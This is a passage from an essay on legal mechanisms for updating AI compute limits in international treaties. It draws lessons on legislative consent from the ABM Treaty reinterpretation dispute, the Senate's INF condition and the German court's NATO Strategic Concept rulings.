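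Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s from the start. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But after two years of progress at e = 3, the equivalent limit would be nine times lower, and the same chips could reach it in under three months.

Aarne and Petrie give a more practical reason for leaving thresholds to governments. Their argument is about which chips to control, but it also applies to training limits. A country that makes its own advanced chips can ignore a threshold it dislikes, so member states have to keep renegotiating and reach some form of consensus. If an expert body outvoted the United States or China, that country would probably stop participating.

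Scher and colleagues' thirty-day rule is a reasonable compromise on speed, but it handles deadlock badly. If the two governments disagree, the Director-General's cut expires and the old limit returns. Because algorithms keep improving, the old limit gets looser in practice every month. A government that wanted the treaty to become ineffective over time could veto every change.

The parties could reverse this by writing the formula into the treaty, so that the limit fell by a fixed proportion each year unless the council decided otherwise. Governments would have consented to the cuts in advance, and a veto would let them continue, preserving the treaty's effect. The difficulty is choosing e, since estimates range from 3 to 60 and the treaty itself would change the rate. If the figure were too high, automatic cuts could soon ban harmless work. A moderate rate that the council had to review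 every year would be safer, but it would need the agreement between Washington and Beijing that is missing in a deadlock.

### Raising the limit again

A treaty that halts AI development until it is safe also needs a way to decide when it is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight treaties, including the main nuclear and naval ones, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave.

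Finke judges possible conditions for ending a treaty by how accurately they track the danger, whether parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave the parties and whether they have precedent. No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Under a condition such as "no serious AI incidents", someone might benefit from staging an incident to keep the treaty in force. Asking experts whether the risk has fallen is more accurate, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts.

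Finke therefore recommends that the treaty run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept them, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Experts would draft the conditions and governments would decide whether to accept them, which suits a choice about acceptable risk. But the arrangement favours whoever wants the limits gone, because the treaty ends unless the parties agree to continue it.

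Reasons to raise the limit and reasons to lower it could also cancel out. Suppose safety research justifies allowing models that would once have needed ten times the compute limit, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for any model by a factor of ten. The right limit is then the number already in the treaty, and leaving it unchanged relaxes the restriction tenfold. The parties could distinguish this from neglect only if they recorded, next to the number, the capability it was meant to allow.

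No government appears to have tabled a treaty text of this kind by early December 2026, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have started an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU has backed over American opposition. It also mentions a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board and reports that the EU is seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. These are plans for institutions and talks, and the treaty computing limits and the clauses for changing them still exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners.

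## What informal updating costs in consent and legitimacy

Some draft AI treaties would let a council or technical body change limits that national parliaments had approved. Legislators in the United States and Germany have already accused their governments of changing an older security treaty without asking them, and the two disputes ended very differently.

### "Other physical principles"

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned that limiting defences would help curb the race to build more missiles. Article I forbade either country to defend its whole territory. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

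The drafters expected the technology to change. Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The two delegations also initialled a set of agreed statements (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). Under Statement D, if systems "based on other physical principles" (lasers, for example) were "created in the future", specific limits on them would need discussion and then agreement under the treaty's amendment article.

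For thirteen years American officials described the treaty according to what became known as the narrow reading. Under that reading, a laser in orbit that could destroy missiles was an ABM system, so Article V banned even testing it. A country could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land, but could not deploy it without a new agreement.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced plans for a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test systems using new physical concepts and banned only their deployment. This broad reading came from a study by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser.

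The May 1987 paper *ABM Treaty Interpretation* gives the main argument for the broad reading of the treaty, which is that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. The negotiating history also gave this reading some support. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, considered the legal question ambiguous. In a secret memo to McFarlane the day after the broadcast, also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he wrote that the Soviets had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems and had only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying them.

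The argument from Statement D is weaker than it looks, because the statement's opening words, "In order to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems", assume that the treaty's ban on deployment already covers new technology. The ban can cover a laser only if a laser counts as an "ABM system", and then Article V should cover the laser too. Otherwise the ban would have to come from Statement D itself, which only promises to discuss limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, some people held that the treaty allowed deployment of new technology as well. That view is more consistent than Sofaer's, but it would have left the treaty restricting little beyond the technology of 1972.

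Nitze also warned that the new reading could backfire. The US accusation that the Soviets were building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading another agreed statement in the light of the whole treaty. If Washington read single sentences in isolation, Moscow could do the same. Besides, the planned five-year, $26 billion SDI programme fitted within the narrow reading.

In the White House directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (11 October 1985), Reagan wrote that the broad reading was "fully justified" but that SDI would stay within the narrow one. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that the Soviets had called the programme a potential violation, that many European allies opposed the new reading, and that the treaty's chief American negotiator thought it would gut the agreement.

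The broad reading had little support under the Vienna Convention. One government's view is not a subsequent agreement, the other party rejected that reading, and thirteen years of practice supported the narrow one.

### What the Senate had been told

The dispute was also constitutional, because the Senate must consent to American treaties by a two-thirds vote. In 1972 officials had explained the ABM Treaty to the Senate using the narrow reading. Joseph Biden and John Ritch recount what followed in *The Treaty Power*. They are not neutral, since Biden was then the senator leading the opposition and Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee.

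Sofaer first claimed that the 1972 hearings supported the broad reading. When senators showed that the hearings did not, he blamed young lawyers on his staff. The administration then argued that an explanation given to the Senate binds a president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it. Sofaer told Biden that senators consent to the treaty that was made, "irrespective of the explanations" they received.

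Biden and Ritch object that nobody can prove the collective motives of a hundred senators. They also point out that senators rarely debate what everyone accepts. This is a strong objection to Sofaer's test, because the test would make the least controversial parts of a treaty the easiest to reinterpret later.

Congress responded first through the budget. Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin attached an amendment to the 1987 defence bill that blocked any test permitted only by the broad reading. In May 1988, the Senate consented to the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with a condition that Biden had drafted. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. The United States could not "agree to or adopt" a different interpretation unless the Senate consented to a new treaty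 or protocol, or Congress passed an act.

Reagan had acted alone, but the words "agree to" mean that the condition also applies when the other party accepts the new reading. The Foreign Relations Committee had considered what would happen if Reagan's successor and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to reinterpret the INF Treaty. That would have been a subsequent agreement under international law, but the president would have had no authority under US law to make it. All the parties to a treaty can therefore consent to a new reading without the consent of a legislature that approved the treaty.

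Senator Arlen Specter complained of a "doctrine of two treaties", one negotiated with foreign powers and another with the Senate (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*). Biden and Ritch reply that nobody had found a real example, and that officials should tell the Senate and the other side the same thing. That answers the problem at ratification but helps less with a treaty whose parties meet regularly for decades. If a condition binds the president to the Senate's understanding, and officials told the Senate that a term excluded something, the president could not later join a consensus that included it. The condition leaves more room on questions that had not arisen, since it sets no Senate understanding for them.

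In July 1993, the Clinton administration declared the narrow reading correct (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). A few years later, Clinton's officials were themselves accused of bypassing the Senate. The treaty limited defences against "strategic" missiles but did not specify what separated them from shorter-range missiles. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* describes the line that the United States and Russia negotiated. Systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would fall outside the treaty, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second with ranges above 3,500 kilometres.

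The White House told Congress in November 1996 that it would sign two new agreements on the ABM Treaty without the Senate's consent. *Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty* (Spring, 1997), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the agreements effectively altered the treaty. The figures defined a word the treaty had left undefined, which is a reason to call them an interpretation, but they also exempted a whole class of weapons. The demarcation agreements never entered into force. According to NTI, a group that works on nuclear threats, the treaty ended on 13 June 2002 after the United States withdrew. Congress had prevented a president from reinterpreting the treaty, but the treaty let either side leave on six months' notice.

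### NATO's new tasks

Germany's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties that regulate the country's political relations. NATO's founding treaty commits its members to defend each other against attack. In Washington in April 1999, NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept that added "crisis response operations", military missions outside that duty, such as those in the Balkans. The German government agreed to the Concept without a vote in the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that this had infringed the Bundestag's rights.

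The German Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the claim on 22 November. It first asked whether the Concept had amended the treaty, which would have required approval. The document's name and form did not matter. The judges saw no intention to amend, because the text had no ratification clause and mostly described threats and general aims. Governments can also amend a treaty by implication, but only if the inconsistency with the old treaty is clearly discernible.

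The Court acknowledged that crisis operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks and that the members had dropped the 1991 Concept's sentence confirming that their rights and obligations were unchanged. It still classified the new tasks as "a further development and a concretisation" of an openly worded treaty, partly because members would decide on each mission by consensus and had no duty to take part.

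The Bundestag does not need to approve a development that falls short of amending the treaty, even if that development is an authentic interpretation under the Vienna Convention. In the Court's view, parliament's original consent authorises the government to develop the treaty, and requiring a new vote each time would create legal uncertainty and make it too hard for the government to act abroad.

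The Court set two limits. The government may not go beyond the "integration programme", the overall scheme that parliament approved when it consented to the treaty. A change does so only if it infringes "essential structural decisions" of the treaty system, so breaching a single provision is not enough. The alliance must also keep serving peace, since the constitution allows Germany to join such systems only for that purpose.

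These limits leave the government much room. A general text is less likely than a precise one to contradict a treaty clearly, so the test encourages vague drafting. Sauer (2002), in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, thought the Court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected a similar claim about German forces in Afghanistan.

The judges conceded that governments might gradually change a treaty without formally amending it, but relied on parliament's other powers to prevent this. The Bundestag can question ministers, control the budget, vote on treaties that admit new members and, most importantly, approve or refuse each deployment of German troops.

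That last power had looked weaker a few days earlier, when the chancellor combined the vote on sending troops to Afghanistan with a vote of confidence in his government. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, in the German Law Journal, criticises this for denying the Bundestag a serious debate on the deployment. Most treaty updates lack even this check. If the parties to an AI treaty agree on a broader meaning of "AI system", parliaments will have no later vote on sending troops, and may get a say only if the new reading requires legislation or money.

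### Objections and replies

Legal scholars had started to ask similar questions about environmental COPs by the early 2000s. Jutta Brunnée accepts that COP decisions loosen the link between a state's obligations and its formal consent, but gives more weight to whether the parties develop their rules through open discussion. Annecoos Wiersema has argued that these decisions can affect the parties' obligations without being binding themselves. If she is right, telling a parliament that a decision is only a recommendation leaves out its possible effect on the state's obligations.

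The usual defence of informal updating is that parliament knew about the COP when it approved the treaty. This is persuasive for a power described in the text, such as the ozone treaty's adjustments, but weaker for a new reading that nobody mentioned during the ratification debate. The American court in the methyl bromide case protected Congress's role, but it left the government free to make agreements abroad that no American court would enforce.

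Governments may not have kept track of what they supposedly accepted. A small delegation can't attend several meetings at once, yet its silence may count as acceptance. When the chemical weapons conference voted on aerosolised drugs in 2021, 65 of its 193 members recorded no position, not even an abstention. Defenders of informal updating can reply that a government must know about an interpretation to accept it, and can still reject it later. But a government can't object until it learns that the others think it has agreed, and a large foreign ministry is more likely to find out than a small one.

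People and companies have no seat at these meetings, and an interpretation may affect them even though no government clearly announced it. The International Law Commission's commentary describes a Hong Kong immigration case in which one side relied on an alleged agreement between Britain and China about their declaration on the territory's future. The evidence was a booklet whose compilers said it was based partly on the "common view" of the two governments. The Court of Final Appeal refused to treat this as an agreement on what the declaration meant.

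The best reply to this objection is that an agreed interpretation usually affects individuals through national law, so a national court can refuse to apply it, as the German tax judges did. Investors had less protection against the NAFTA note, which the ministers applied to claims already under way. Governments could remove much of the unfairness by publishing every agreed interpretation and applying it only to later conduct.

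Experts may also end up making political choices. Venzke and Mendes argue in *The idea of relative authority in European and international law* that the right to decide should depend on the kind of legitimacy each actor can contribute. On that view, a technical panel should estimate what a computing limit would allow, and governments should choose the limit. Similarly, the chemical weapons treaty's members voted on aerosols after hearing from their scientific board. In practice, a scientific estimate often leaves governments only one defensible option, so even a purely advisory panel has some power. But governments that ignored the panel would know less about the effects of the limit they chose.

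### When the words stay the same

A legislature can also lose what it consented to when a treaty's terms are not updated to cover new technology. In the ABM dispute, the broad reading tied "ABM system" to the technology of 1972, while the narrow reading extended the term to new inventions. The Senate had consented to a treaty that prevented nationwide missile defences. The broad reading would have let a president test such defences without changing a word of the treaty.

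A treaty's effect can move away from what states agreed to even if no one reinterprets its text. The chemical weapons schedules lagged behind the Novichok agents, and a fixed computing limit would loosen in practice each year as algorithms improved. A parliament that had ratified such a limit might never have voted for the looser version.

Later parliaments can also object, because treaties restrict what future majorities can legislate. To address this, *Treaty Rigidity and Domestic Democracy* proposes requiring governments to include exit clauses and political reform mechanisms when they conclude treaties, and to justify the restrictions. It rejects the simpler solution of letting parliaments legislate in breach of a treaty, because that would undermine the benefits of having one. On this view, a way to change the treaty makes it more democratic, but the change should come through a political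 procedure rather than a quiet agreement between officials.

The harm from informal updating is easier to see than the harm from an outdated definition. When a conference adopts a controversial reading, opponents have a text to challenge and usually a government to blame. A term that slowly stops working may prompt no vote or lawsuit because nobody has decided anything. This is a reason to tolerate some informal updating, provided that governments do it openly, but it does not justify using interpretation to make changes that the drafters deliberately left to a new treaty.

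### Safeguards in use

Of the safeguards governments have tried, opt-outs protect consent most directly. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium and kept whaling lawfully, and states that reject an amendment to the 1968 road traffic convention are not bound by it. Opting out is fairly harmless for driverless cars, because each country decides what may use its own roads. Opting out of a limit on AI training would be much more dangerous, because a model trained in one country could endanger all the others. A state with the right to opt out may also still leave the treaty, as Japan left the whaling convention.

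Telling parliament in advance is easier and seems to have worked better. According to the Constitutional Court, the German government explained its plans for NATO's Strategic Concept to the Bundestag beforehand and answered questions. American law required annual reports to Congress on how weapons programmes affected arms control. Biden and Ritch point out that the Reagan administration's early reports had described the ABM Treaty in the traditional way, which made the reversal hard to hide. The White House's notice in November 1996 gave critics like Spring time to organise. But notice is of little use to a legislature that cannot act on it, and Congress could stop the SDI tests because it controlled the money.

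Published reasons let outsiders check whether a government is interpreting a treaty or changing it. Sofaer's case rested on classified memoranda, which senators could read only in a special room in the Capitol. He testified in March 1987, seventeen months after the announcement, that documents were still turning up in boxes. The 2011 Basel decision on counting ratifications is a better model because the parties stated which article they were interpreting and how. If conferences also stated when they were not interpreting a treaty, negotiators who became wary after the climate opinion would have less reason to resist ambitious language.

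Limits on a delegated power work only if a court will enforce them. The German court has defined the limits of NATO's development but did not find that the government had crossed them in either case. The EU's courts have been stricter, as the cases on sea borders and vacuum cleaner labels showed, partly because German judges give the government wide discretion in foreign policy. Courts would probably review an AI treaty leniently, as the German court does, because most disputes about it would concern foreign policy.

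Expiry dates are common for permissions and rarer for definitions. The ozone treaty's parties approved methyl bromide exemptions for particular years, and the European Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold runs for renewable five-year periods. If an agreed definition lapsed, companies and courts would not know whether the old meaning had returned. Setting a date to review the definition avoids this problem, but governments still have to use the review. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years and set up a standing commission to consider, among other things, ambiguous situations and possible amendments, but the Reagan administration instead announced its new reading of the treaty on a Sunday television programme.
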